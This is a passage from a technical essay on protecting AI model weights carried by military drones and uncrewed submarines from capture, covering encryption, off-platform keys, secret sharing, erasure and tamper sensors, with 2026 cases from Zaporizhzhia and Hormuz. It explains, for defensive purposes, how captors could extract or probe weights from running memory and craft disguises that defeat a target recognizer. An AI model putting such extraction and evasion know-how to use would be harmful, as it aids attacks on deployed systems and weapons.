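- The encrypted weights but no key. The model is still secret, and stays secret if nobody ever leaks the key. The owner has to destroy every copy of that key, including those at the depot, because the opponent can keep the encrypted file for years.
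- Both. It is too late for this model, but the owner needs new keys before sending out the next one. Otherwise the opponent may be able to decrypt that as well.

The courier aircraft that crashed in 1965 did little damage because nobody had yet used the keys on board. An owner of AI models can likewise lose an unused key with little harm, but not plaintext weights.

### What an opponent can do with the weights

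The simplest use of a copied model is to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that versions of the Nvidia Jetson Orin, the small computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones, start at $249, so getting hardware is no obstacle for models that run on it. How much the opponent gains depends on what they could have built without the copy. A state with its own AI industry might save a few months of work, while an armed group might acquire something it could never have trained. A copied target recognizer may also need more training before it is useful, because its original owner trained it to find the opponent's equipment, not the owner's. The advantage lasts until the opponent could have got an equally good model another way, which may not take long for ordinary object recognition.

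Knowing the weights also makes it much easier to defeat the model. A white-box attack is an attack on a model's behaviour by someone who has its weights. The small unit shows why the weights help so much. Call its two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, so that its score is

*s* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂

and suppose that it reports a target whenever *s* is above 1. With inputs of 3 and 4 the score is 2, and the unit reports a target. Anyone who can see the weights knows that each change in *x*₁ counts double. Lowering *x*₁ from 3 to 2.4 brings the score down to 0.8 and hides the target, while raising *x*₂ by the same 0.6 would leave the score at 1.4. For a real recognizer, a computer can work out the effect of every pixel in the same way and look for the smallest change to a vehicle's paint that makes the score collapse.

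The defenders of Zaporizhzhia, who prop plastic sheeting around propane tanks, have to wait for the next attack to learn whether it works. If they had the model's weights, they could test thousands of arrangements on a computer overnight, although a pattern that works there may fail in rain or from an unexpected angle. The harm to the model's owner starts only after someone has designed, made and distributed the disguise, and it lasts as long as the owner flies that model or a closely related one.

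An opponent can use knowledge of the model's targets and limits much sooner. A defender who learns that a drone looks for fuel tanks can move or cover them the same day, without doing any mathematics. If the defender learns that the model was trained only on daylight images, they can move vehicles at night. This knowledge stays useful until the owner changes the targets or fixes the weakness. Opponents can learn some of it without capturing a drone, by watching what the drones hit and miss.

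Finally, the weights may retain traces of the training data. Researchers have extracted recognizable training examples from some models, mainly large ones that generate text or images. Other methods estimate whether a particular image was in the training set. A small recognizer with a handful of classes probably reveals much less. But if the training set included secret reconnaissance photographs, even a trace could show what a satellite or an agent had been able to see. That could matter for years after the last drone with the model has flown, and retraining would not remove the traces from copies already taken.

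Replacing the model every month shortens the time a disguise tailored to it will work, but doesn't protect the source of a training photograph. If the owner trained the model only on public or simulated images, the lasting harm mostly disappears, and the protection only has to hold while the model is in service.

### What investigators read in Zaporizhzhia

The New York Times published its report on the Zaporizhzhia drones on 24 August 2026. Meduza's summary, The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* and DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) all describe the terrain images and the targeting code that investigators read. None of them mentions weights, and neither does the Tom's Hardware article. DroneXL refers to readable code showing a "propane-tank classifier", but that is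 DroneXL's phrase, not the investigators'. It is therefore unclear whether the investigators also had the weights.

An adversary can learn a model's targets without access to its weights. A recognizer typically outputs a numerical score for each class, without the class's name. The names, such as "propane tank", are usually stored in a short list elsewhere so that programmers can tell which score is which, and other code decides which classes the drone should attack. Encrypting the weights but leaving this list readable would still reveal the targets.

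According to Meduza, the drone could compare the terrain images with the view from its camera to stay on its programmed course, so a set of these images may show where the drone was meant to fly. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia has put up roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and knowing the expected approach of the next drone would help in deciding where to hang more. That information goes out of date when the attacker picks another route.

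The code also served as evidence. As DroneXL points out, a chip on a circuit board proves only that the hardware was there, and the code let investigators show what the hardware was for. They had other evidence that the drones flew without a pilot, including the absence of antennas, but the code connected the onboard computer to particular kinds of target. An owner who wants to be able to deny how a weapon chooses its targets has a reason to protect the code even if the enemy could not use it to copy or defeat anything.

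The Ukrainians could have learned some of what they know without opening the computer. According to DroneXL, local air defence officials told the New York Times that the tests had concentrated on petrol station pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, and that they did not know why Russia had chosen these. The strikes alone could have revealed the targets. The system's limits were also visible, since The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station. This knowledge may become outdated. Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes in order to fix them.

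If several weapons share a model, losing one type may expose the others. DroneXL quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist advising Ukraine's defence minister, who wrote three days before the fatal attack that Russia was using another drone, the V2U, to train its neural network. If the Molniya runs a version of the same network, weights from either drone would help an opponent against both. However, an expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the Molniya system as trained in simulation, in which case there may be few secret photographs to recover from it.

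### The Dive-LD in Iranian hands

On 8 September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced they had captured a Dive-LD, an uncrewed US Navy submarine, at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. The American company Anduril makes the 19-foot vehicle, which can operate for about ten days at a time and costs about $2.5 million (Military Times, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Tim Hawkins, a US spokesman, told DefenseScoop that the vehicle had broken down more than a day earlier (*U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*). Anduril later confirmed the loss.

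Washington played down the capture. Reuters' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that Hawkins called the vehicle an older model and said that it had not gathered sensitive data and had no classified sonar or radar on board. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* called the vehicle "unclassified", which goes further than Hawkins did. He did not mention its software, its keys or any model it carried. Anyone judging a claim that a captured platform gives nothing away should check it against a list of everything on board, and Hawkins's statement leaves out most of that list.

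Analysts also doubted that Iran had gained much, though for other reasons. Those Reuters consulted thought Iran was unlikely to gain a decisive military advantage. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said that Iranian engineers could certainly work out the mechanical systems but that the software had built-in defences, which he did not describe. Sandboxx, a military news site, reports that the designers used as many off-the-shelf parts as they could. It says Iran might learn something about Lattice, Anduril's command and control software. But it adds that Lattice runs largely off the vehicle, and any part kept on a server ashore would not be in the wreck.

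TWZ's *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy’s Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* argues that the loss still matters because, even without sensitive sensors, the Dive-LD is a modern system in operational service. Its capabilities and limits are worth knowing, and Iran could share the drone with Russia and China. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy told Reuters that the drone could help the Guards improve their own designs. The vehicle was an older model, but that is only partly reassuring. Reuters reports that the Dive-LD was the testbed for Ghost Shark, Australia's new large underwater drone, and software often passes from one generation to the next with few changes.

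In *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*, Binnie quotes Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, as saying that the company built the vehicle for places where "capture is an expected possibility", a defence close to the second of Kerckhoffs's requirements. This defence is convincing for the hull, motors and batteries, because copying them takes engineers, materials and a factory, and the original owner can go on using the same design. But a file of weights can be copied in minutes, and whether its owner can go on using the same model depends on how well the model stands up to someone who has studied it. A designer who expects capture therefore also has to decide what the captor will find on the vehicle.

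Whether the computer was still running may matter more than the age of the vehicle. According to Reuters, Iran's embassy in Ghana joked that the submarine was "still blinking" when the Guards picked it up. A joke on social media is poor evidence, and a blinking light doesn't necessarily mean the main computer was on. But a vehicle that can no longer move may still have power, and if this one had both power and decrypted weights in memory, encryption at rest would not have protected them.

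Two weeks after the capture, a spokesman for the Guards said reverse engineering would now begin, according to Press TV's *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026), a report by Iranian state media. Xinhua's *Iran's IRGC says captured 2nd U.S. unmanned submersible in Hormuz Strait* (2026) reports that the Guards announced on 27 September that they had captured a second vehicle, a REMUS 600, and had given it to specialists for data recovery. Hawkins denied this, saying US forces had all their operating vehicles under control, according to Zerkalo.az's *CENTCOM отверг утверждения КСИР о перехвате американского аппарата*. Only the owner can check such a claim by counting its vehicles, and it may have to decide whether to replace keys and models while the claim is still in dispute.

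### Sorting what is on board

A designer can sort the contents of a platform by asking the following questions about each file:

1. Does the mission need it on board? If not, remove it.
2. Could the opponent get the same thing without a capture, by downloading it, buying it or watching the platform at work? If so, treat it as the machine and spend nothing on hiding it.
3. Could the owner replace it quickly and cheaply, and would this stop further harm? If so, treat it as a key. Store it apart from what it protects, give it a short cryptoperiod and erase it when capture threatens.
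4. If replacement is slow or would not stop the harm, treat it as a message. Encrypt it in storage under an off-platform key.
5. For everything treated as a message, what would it cost if the opponent captured the platform while it was running? If the owner could not bear the cost, the file should not be on board in that form.

The answers below might apply to a typical platform. Base weights here are those of a general model, and specialized weights come from further training for the mission. Sometimes the specialized weights take the form of an adapter, a small set of extra weights the owner adds to the base model.

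| Item | What its loss costs | What replacing it achieves | Treat it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Little, if it is a published one | Little | Machine |
| Code | Shows how the platform works and makes its flaws easier to find | Fixes particular flaws | Machine, after moving keys and target names out of it |
| Base weights | Nothing if they are public, but an expensive capability if the owner trained them privately | Little, at high cost | Machine if public, message if private |
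| Specialized weights | Copying, disguises tailored to the model, perhaps traces of training data | Makes the copy less accurate after weeks or months | Message |
| Maps | The route and the area of interest | Protects the next route, if the owner changes it | Message, limited to the area of the mission |
| Target lists | Tells defenders what to hide or guard | Little, unless the targets change too | Message, or leave the names out |
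| Keys | Whatever they can decrypt | Protects whatever the opponent has not yet read | Key |

The harm from losing an item depends on what the opponent can combine it with. A specialized model stored as a single file contains knowledge from the secret training data even if its base is public, so the owner has to protect the whole file. A list of class numbers without names reveals little by itself, but an opponent who also has the weights can work out the names by feeding the model pictures of tanks, lorries and petrol pumps and seeing which score rises.

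If the Molniya's makers had asked the first question, they could have removed the readable target names, which investigators found useful. The drone does not need those names to fly, so the makers could have kept them at the factory and loaded only numbers. The drone does need terrain images to navigate, but the makers could have limited them to the planned route. For both the images and the weights, the answer to the fourth question is encryption. The fifth question is easier to answer for the images, because an opponent who reads them from a running drone learns one route, which the next drone can avoid. An opponent who reads the weights has the model that the next drone will probably carry too.

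## Encrypting stored weights and keeping the key off the platform

A short key can encrypt any amount of stored data, including a model's weights. A small language model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per weight, while a 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes. Over a radio link that carries 10,000 bits a second, sending the key would take about a fortieth of a second and sending the weights would take 37 days. The owner can therefore load the encrypted weights in a workshop weeks ahead and hold back the key until the platform is about to leave. Most of the difficulty is in handling the key after it is loaded.

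### Envelope encryption

Engineers usually use two keys for this and call the arrangement envelope encryption. A data key *D* encrypts the weights *W*, and a second key *K*, held somewhere else, encrypts the data key. The platform stores the two results,

*C* = Enc(*D*, *W*) and *B* = Enc(*K*, *D*),

where Enc stands for a standard cipher such as AES. The sequence is as follows:

1. In a secure workshop, the owner generates *D* at random, encrypts the weights with it, and encrypts *D* with *K*.
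2. The owner copies *C* and *B* to the platform's storage. *K* stays behind.
3. Before the mission, the platform obtains *D*. Either somebody brings *K* to the platform, which then decrypts *B* itself, or the platform sends *B* to the holder of *K* and gets *D* back over a protected connection. Sending *B* out is safer, because *K* never comes near the platform.
4. The platform decrypts *C* into volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, and checks that nobody has altered the weights. At 1 GB a second this takes four seconds.
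5. The platform erases *D*, and *K* too if it was there. The plaintext weights stay in memory until the platform erases them or loses power.

With two keys, the owner can change *K* by re-encrypting 32 bytes instead of 4 GB, and whoever looks after *K* never has to handle the weights. Keeping the drones separate requires a different *D* for each one, as well as a different *K*. If a factory encrypts the weights once, copies the same *C* to 1,000 drones, and encrypts *D* under a different *K* for each, then *D* from any one drone decrypts the storage of all the others. Using a different *D* for each drone adds a little over an hour of computing for the whole batch, at four seconds per encryption. Changing *K* after *D* has leaked doesn't help, because the leaked *D* still decrypts *C*.

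Step 4 also assumes that the working memory is volatile. Some chips for small devices save energy by keeping the weights in memory that holds its contents without power. Ovy, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Situ Encryption of Single-Transistor Nonvolatile Memories without Density Loss*, warn that somebody with physical access can read plaintext weights from such memory and clone the model. They propose memory cells that hold each bit in encrypted form and decrypt it as the chip reads it, partly because a separate AES circuit slows a small device and takes up chip area and energy. They demonstrated this on an array of 8 by 6 cells, which is too small to hold a whole model.

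### Four places to hold the key

| Where the key is | Without a link | After a restart in the field | On capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token the crew plugs in before launch | The platform works | The model stays locked until the crew can reach the platform | The captor has no key unless the token was on board or the crew lost it too |
| A server that releases the key after attestation | The platform works only if it got the key beforehand | It needs the link again | The owner can tell the server to refuse further requests |
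| A secure chip on the platform | The platform works | The model restarts by itself | The captor has everything needed to start the model |
| Shares spread over several platforms | It works if enough platforms can reach each other | It needs enough of the others in range | One share is useless, but enough shares give the key |

The last column applies to a platform that is switched off. In all four cases, a platform captured while running has plaintext weights in memory.

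A token is the simplest arrangement and resembles the crypto-ignition key of a secure telephone. Its weakness is that a loose connector or a dip in battery voltage can restart a drone's computer in mid-flight, when the token is kilometres away. The designer can have the drone fly home without the model or switch to a less sensitive one. Alternatively, a small memory with its own battery can keep *D* throughout the flight, but then a drone that crashes with that battery intact has its key on board.

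Crews may also defeat the arrangement for convenience. The soldiers with VINSON radios kept a loaded fill device overnight so they could rekey in the morning, and a crew launching twenty drones under fire might well leave the tokens plugged in.

With a server, a typical release after attestation works like this:

1. The drone asks for its key. The server answers with a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse a recorded reply.
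2. A chip on the drone signs the random number together with a digital fingerprint of the software that has started.
3. The server checks that the signature belongs to a registered drone and that the fingerprint belongs to approved software.
4. The server encrypts *D* so that only that chip can decrypt it, and sends it.

Remote attestation proves to the key server which machine is requesting the key and what software it is running, but not who has the machine. A captured drone still passes if its software is unchanged. The server therefore also needs to require something the captor cannot provide, such as approval from an officer at the launch site for each start. The drone's reported position is weaker evidence because the captor can feed the drone false satellite signals.

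Keeping the key on a server also requires a link when the platform needs the key. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (Campbell, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, estimates that a drone swarm may be cut off for minutes to hours, a maritime patrol platform for hours to days, and a ground sensor for days to weeks. Campbell proposes loading keys and rules before the mission and letting the platform's privileges shrink over time unless somebody renews them. This could limit how long a lost platform can still start its model. But a key does not expire by itself, so if the platform holds the key, the limit depends on the platform's software and clock. Campbell lists turning back the clock among the attacks to guard against. A server can enforce a deadline more reliably because the captor does not control it.

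### Splitting the key among several platforms

Adi Shamir's threshold scheme, published in 1979, splits a key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them reproduce it, while *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. For a threshold of two, the scheme uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. In a toy example, the key is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11.

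1. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The key is the value at *x* = 0.
2. Drone 1 gets *f*(1) = 10. Drone 2 gets *f*(2) = 13, which leaves 2. Drone 3 gets *f*(3) = 16, which leaves 5.
3. Drones 1 and 2 combine their shares. The slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11, so the value at zero is 10 − 3 = 7.

Someone who has only drone 1's share knows that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. For each of the eleven possible keys there is exactly one slope that makes this true, so all eleven remain equally likely. A real key needs a prime number larger than 2²⁵⁶ instead of 11, and a threshold of *k* needs a curve with more terms,

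*f*(*x*) = *S* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

where *S* is the key and the other coefficients are random.

Suppose ten drones carry one share of the key each, and each has a 10% chance, independently of the others, of reaching the opponent with its share readable. If three shares are enough to recover the key, the opponent has a 7% chance of getting them. Raising the threshold to five cuts this to about 0.2%, but a drone that restarts must find four others in range. If six drones are lost, the remaining four cannot recover the key.

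The scheme suits platforms that fly together and return. One-way attack drones carry all their shares towards the opponent, and drones that keep radio silence, like those at Zaporizhzhia, cannot exchange shares in flight. The drone that combines the shares holds the whole key in memory until it erases the key.

### A key sealed in an onboard chip

Manufacturers often recommend a secure chip, a small component built to resist opening and probing. The owner seals *D* in the chip, which releases it only if the approved software has started. This protects the weights from a thief who takes only the storage card and from someone who replaces the software with a program that copies them out.

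A captor who has the whole platform can turn it on. The approved software then starts, the chip releases *D*, and the software decrypts the weights. The captor still has to get the weights out of the machine, perhaps by attacking its memory or the chip, but does not need to find a key. The key therefore does not count as off-platform, however well the chip protects it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology writes the cryptographic rules for American civilian agencies. Its draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) compares a key to the combination of a safe. Sealing the key in an onboard chip is like locking the combination in a smaller safe and sending out both safes together. How long this delays an attacker depends on how well the chip resists being broken into.

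A supplier might also say that its device stores no key, which can be true but may add little protection if the device is captured. Ovy and colleagues suggest deriving keys from tiny random differences between the memory cells of each chip, a technique known as a physically unclonable function. The chip does not need to keep the key while it is off because it can derive it again when it has power, which a captor can supply.

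A chip can be part of an off-platform scheme if it also requires an outside input. For instance, it might compute *D* from its own secret and a random number on the crew's token, so that neither is enough alone, as with the crypto-ignition key. The drone can then no longer restart by itself.

### How Apple encrypts Core ML models

Apple offers app developers a commercial version of this protection. *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (Katti and Durant, 2020) explains how encryption works in Core ML, Apple's software for running AI models on phones and computers. The developer's programming tool requests a key from Apple's servers, which keep the key and send back a copy. The tool then encrypts the model, and the app includes the encrypted file. When the app first loads the model, the phone's operating system fetches the key and stores it, so the app can later load the same model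 without a network connection. The decrypted model exists only in memory.

The key is therefore not on the phone until the model is first used, and it stays there afterwards. This makes sense for a phone, because users expect apps to work offline. A drone built the same way would carry its key on every flight if someone had loaded the model once in a factory test. Apple and the developer's computer also have copies of the key, and Katti and Durant suggest sharing the key file through the development team's repository.

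Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, tried to defeat Core ML's model encryption. He found that it uses AES with a 128-bit key, but he could not extract the key because Apple's copy-protection system, FairPlay, handles it in heavily disguised code. He then attached a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, to an app that had already loaded its model. This let him run the model on his own inputs and change its predictions, but he never obtained a copy of the weights. Someone who did this with a captured target recognizer could show it pictures of disguised vehicles and see which ones it missed, although having the weights would make the search much faster.

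Fetching keys from a server can also fail without an attack. In *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, a July 2025 thread on Apple's developer forum, two teams reported that their released apps had suddenly stopped loading models because the request for the key failed. One team said its app worked again the next day and suspected a temporary fault on Apple's side. It also said that all its users had seen the error, which is odd, because a phone that had already stored the key should not have needed the server. A drone unit that depended on such a server could lose a day of flying to a similar fault.

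The accepted answer in an earlier thread, *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, suggests loading the encrypted model when the user first opens the app, because the phone stores the key then. A drone crew can likewise load the model while the drone is connected to the ground station, and find out before take-off if the key has not arrived.

### What a captor finds

The table applies when the key comes from outside the platform, the platform erases *D* after decrypting the weights, and no plaintext reaches its storage.

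| State at capture | Secrets in memory | What the captor can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off before keying | None | *C* and *B*, which are unreadable without *K* |
| Idle but keyed | *D* | *D*, and with it the weights |
| Running | The plaintext weights | The weights, or at least the use of the model |
| Crashed with power | Usually still the plaintext weights | The same as when running, until the battery runs down or something erases the memory |
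| Crashed without power | None, once the memory has faded | *C* and *B*, unless the platform wrote something readable to storage |

Once a drone has its decryption key, a raid on the launch site could expose its model even if the model isn't running. If a crew loads the keys into twenty drones six hours before launch, the drones spend a total of 120 drone-hours on the ground in this state. Loading the keys ten minutes before launch reduces the total to a little over three.

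Whether a crash cuts power to the computer matters most for platforms that can fail without a hard impact. A drone that hits the ground at speed may well break its battery connection, but an underwater vehicle that loses propulsion, as the Dive-LD apparently did, can drift for a day with its computer running. A designer can have such a vehicle shut down its computer whenever it has been out of action for, say, ten minutes.

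Ordinary working memory keeps its contents briefly after losing power, usually for seconds but longer in the cold. An opponent has little time to recover this leftover data, called remanence, unless they are already at the crash site, but data left in storage can last for years. Many operating systems move part of the working memory to storage when it runs short, or save a copy of it after a software failure for debugging. On a drone, either feature could write plaintext weights to permanent storage.

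Deleting the file afterwards may not be enough. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), NIST's guide to removing data from equipment, explains that flash storage has spare cells that ordinary commands can't reach. A drive might hold 1,024 GB but make only 900 GB available to the user, and old data can remain in the rest even after the user has overwritten every file. The safest course is to disable both features and never to store plaintext weights on the platform, even for a test.

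### Erasing the key and the weights

Zeroization removes the key, and cryptographic erasure uses this to remove the data as well. Once every copy of a key is gone, whatever it encrypted is unreadable for good. Chandramouli and Hibbard, in the public draft of July 2025, put the time for this at a fraction of a second, however large the storage. By comparison, shooting a hole through a storage device may leave parts that a laboratory can still read. The draft recommends considering cryptographic erasure on these conditions, among others:

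- The owner encrypted all the data before storing it. If somebody stored sensitive data first and switched on encryption later, the method is unsuitable.
- The owner knows where the device keeps the key, and any key that encrypts it, and can erase those places.
- The owner erases every copy of the key. If there are backups elsewhere, somebody could use one later to recover the data.

The last condition is hard to meet with an off-platform key, because somebody else holds the key by design. After a drone erases *D*, it still has *B*, and the depot still has the *K* that decrypts *B*, so the drone's contents are locked but not yet erased. To complete the erasure, the depot has to destroy its copies of *K* and *D* for that drone. This is easy if each drone has its own, but if the whole fleet shares *K*, destroying it locks every other drone too. According to NIST's September 2025 announcement,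 the final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* now clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable and points to ISO/IEC 19790 for erasing keys.

Cryptographic erasure doesn't affect plaintext. If the drone is running, its memory holds 4 GB of decrypted weights, which stay readable even after every key is destroyed. The software also has to overwrite them, which takes 0.4 seconds at 10 GB a second if the processor still works. If it doesn't, something has to cut the power so that the data in memory decays.

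### Tamper sensors and the NIST levels

A crew rarely stands next to a drone when it is captured, so erasure has to be automatic. A sensor might detect an opened cover, light inside the case, or a long period without movement. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), usually known as FIPS 140-3, is the current American standard for equipment that holds keys and is based on ISO/IEC 19790. It has four levels, and AMD's *Physical Security* summarizes what they require of the hardware:

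| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Visible signs of tampering, and a casing that hides the inside |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that detects tampering at covers and doors and responds by erasing unprotected secrets immediately |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure |

A drone that will not come back needs automatic protection, which starts at level 3 of the FIPS 140-3 standard, because visible signs of tampering are of little use on it. *Tidying Up*, a blog post on the erasure rules, explains that a device must overwrite its secrets with zeros, ones or random data, erase any checksums of them, treat the secrets as inaccessible from then on, and indicate that it has finished. At level 1, a device can meet the erasure requirement by having an operator follow written instructions, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG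 Announcements*, a log of changes to the official guidance. A buyer should therefore ask who or what starts the erasure.

The certificate covers a cryptographic module, which might be a single chip. If the weights are in ordinary memory next to the chip, a level 4 certificate for the chip doesn't mean that anything will erase them. According to the standard, meeting its requirements is not sufficient to make a module secure. The standard covers sensitive but unclassified information, and agencies may use equipment approved for classified use instead, so a weapon may come under stricter rules.

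Automatic erasure can also trigger by mistake on a drone that nobody has captured. Boak found the early attempts at automatic zeroizing disappointing, and drones face vibration, heat and rough landings that could set it off. Suppose a military unit flies 1,000 drone missions. Twenty drones come down intact, with power, where the opponent can reach them, and the sensor erases the memory in 90% of these cases. It also erases the memory by mistake on 1% of the other flights. The unit prevents 18 exposures and loses about ten missions.

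If the drone erases its key only when two such sensors agree, and their errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one in 10,000 flights. But the share of captures in which erasure fails rises from 10% to 19%, because a miss by either sensor now prevents it. It may be better to switch on the sensors only after the drone has come down. A false alarm in flight may lead to the loss of the drone, while one on the ground only requires a friendly crew to visit it with the token.

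### Fifty lost drones

Even good protection fails sometimes, and a fleet gives the opponent many attempts. Suppose each lost drone gives a 2% chance of recovering the weights. This might be because one in five comes down intact within the opponent's reach, one in five of those still has power, and the opponent manages to read the memory half the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02). If the losses are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* drones gives up the weights is

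1 − 0.98ᴺ

which is 18% after 10 losses, about even after 35, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. To keep the risk below 10% over 50 losses, the owner needs a chance of about 0.2% per drone, roughly a tenth of the assumed figure. Making half of the intact drones cut their own power would bring the chance per drone down to 1%, but the fleet's risk over 50 losses would still be 39%.

If 50 lost radios each had their own key and the same 2% chance of having it extracted, the owner would lose one radio's traffic on average. When drones all carry the same model, extracting one key exposes the model used by the whole fleet, even if every drone has its own key.

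Separate keys do help against a stolen key. Suppose an opponent holds 50 switched-off wrecks from a fleet of 1,000 drones, and a spy copies one drone's key at the depot. If the whole fleet shares a key, the spy can decrypt the weights on any of the wrecks. If each drone has its own key, a key chosen at random has only a 5% chance of fitting one of them.

The figure of 64% assumes that attacks on different drones succeed or fail independently. This is doubtful for several reasons, some of which would raise the risk and others lower it. Drones of the same type share their flaws. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that the design has a flaw an opponent can exploit on every unit, and otherwise no attack works. The risk after 50 losses is then still 2%, but an opponent who finds the flaw can also read every later model the fleet carries.

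Practice raises the chance of success on later drones, because an engineer learns from the computers already ruined. If the chance is 2% for each of the first ten drones and 10% for each of the next forty, the total risk is about 99%. Losses also come in clusters, since one jammer may bring down a whole group of drones with their batteries still charged. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting when a model will leak, and a low chance per drone is reassuring only if the total risk across the expected losses is also low.

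### Checks before fielding

An owner can test most of these points on a few platforms. The testers should not be the people who designed the protection.

1. Switch on a platform with no token, no link and no other platform in range. If the model runs, the key is on board, whatever the documents call it.
2. Fly a platform, cut its power while it is decrypting the weights, and make its software crash. After each test, copy the entire storage, including the spare cells if the laboratory can reach them, and search it for sequences of numbers from the plaintext weights. There should be none.
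3. Interrupt the power for one second in flight over a test range. Record whether the model comes back and where the key came from.
4. Report a platform as lost, then use that same platform, with its software unaltered, to ask the server for its key. The server should refuse.
5. Leave a running platform in a field, as if it had made a forced landing, and measure how long the weights stay in memory. Compare this with the time an opponent would need to reach it.
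6. Trigger the erasure and examine the memory itself. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend inspecting the results of an erasure, and a message on the screen that it has finished is weaker evidence.
7. List every copy of one platform's keys, including those on developers' computers and in backups. Destroy them all, then try to decrypt that platform's storage.
8. Carry the platform by lorry, leave it in the sun and fly it normally for several weeks with the sensors recording but not erasing. Count the false alarms before connecting the sensors to the eraser.

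## Protecting the weights while the model runs

Once a drone has used its off-platform key to decrypt the model, withholding or changing the key no longer protects the weights in its memory. Protection then depends on how many parts of the computer hold unencrypted weights and how hard those parts are for an attacker to reach.

### The path from storage to the arithmetic

Software reads the encrypted weights from storage, decrypts them and puts the result in main memory, the working memory on separate chips beside the processor. An accelerator, the part of the processor that does most of the multiplying and adding, then fetches the weights in small blocks as it needs them. On a computer with no further protection, the weights are exposed as follows:

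| Place | Form of the weights | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Someone who also has the key |
| Main memory | Plaintext, the whole model | Software with full privileges, any component that reads memory directly, or someone who chills the chips and reads them just after a power cut |
| Wires between memory and processor | Plaintext, as the accelerator fetches it | Someone who attaches a probe |
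| Memory inside the accelerator | Plaintext, a small part at a time | The accelerator's next program, if nothing clears the memory first |
| Arithmetic circuits | Plaintext, a few weights at a time | Someone who measures power use or radio emission |

Main memory is the biggest target because it holds the whole model for the whole mission. The graphics card in a desktop computer usually has its own memory, but on a Jetson the general-purpose processor and the accelerator share memory chips. This saves space, power and copying, but it also means a program with root privileges, which give full control of the operating system, can usually reach the memory the accelerator is using.

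Hiding the weights isn't enough if the results of each calculation stay readable. In the small unit with weights 2 and −1, inputs of 1 and 0 give an output of 2, and inputs of 0 and 1 give −1, so someone who can choose the inputs can work out both weights in two trials. A layer of a real network takes many more trials, and the layers around it make the weights harder to calculate. But a platform that encrypts its weights and leaves every layer's inputs and outputs readable in main memory gives a captor most of what they need to calculate the weights.

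### Eighty gigabytes a second

It is safer to leave the weights encrypted in main memory and decrypt them on the way to the accelerator, but decryption then has to be fast enough to supply the weights as the model needs them.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. The memory inside an edge accelerator holds only a few megabytes, so a 4 GB model has to come in from main memory again each time. At 20 tokens a second this means reading

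4 GB × 20 = 80 GB

every second. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token reads less, and so does one that works on several requests at once and shares each fetch among them.

Nvidia's comparison of its Jetson developer kits gives the memory bandwidth, which is the most data that each board can move between memory and processor in a second:

| Board | Memory bandwidth | Share needed for 80 GB/s | Upper limit for a 4 GB model |
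|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 102 GB/s | 78% | 25 tokens/s |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 204.8 GB/s | 39% | 51 tokens/s |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 273 GB/s | 29% | 68 tokens/s |

Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a language model runs. Nvidia credits the faster text generation on its Thor boards to higher bandwidth and 4-bit weights, which halve the data moved compared with 8-bit weights. If the weights are decrypted more slowly than memory can deliver them, the model slows down in proportion.

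Image recognizers need much less memory bandwidth. One with 10 million 16-bit weights takes up 20 MB, so processing 30 frames a second means reading 0.6 GB/s. A claim that decryption adds almost no overhead may therefore hold for a small recognizer but not for a language model on the same drone.

### Tessera: decrypting inside the chip

*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes hardware that would protect the weights while the model runs on computers with shared memory. The design assumes that the processor chip can be trusted, but that the attacker has root privileges, can make other components read memory, can probe the memory chips and wires, and can replay or rearrange the encrypted data. It does not cover attackers who open the chip, induce faults in it, measure its side channels or tamper with it at the factory.

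Naskar demonstrated the problem by loading three networks on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older board: ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, which classify images, and DistilBERT-Tiny, which processes text. A separate program with root privileges found the weights in memory and copied every byte of all three networks, using ordinary operating-system functions and without exploiting any flaw. The experiment doesn't show how a captor would get root privileges on a locked-down machine.

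Tessera puts a decryption engine on the path between main memory and the accelerator. Main memory holds only ciphertext, and plaintext appears only in the accelerator's internal memory, one small block at a time. The steps are:

1. The accelerator asks for the 64 bytes at address *P*.
2. While the memory looks them up, the engine uses AES to compute a keystream, a string of random-looking bits, from the key *k* and the address:

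   *S* = AES(*k*, nonce ‖ ⌊*P*/64⌋).

The nonce is a number used for only one model, and ‖ means joining the two values end to end.
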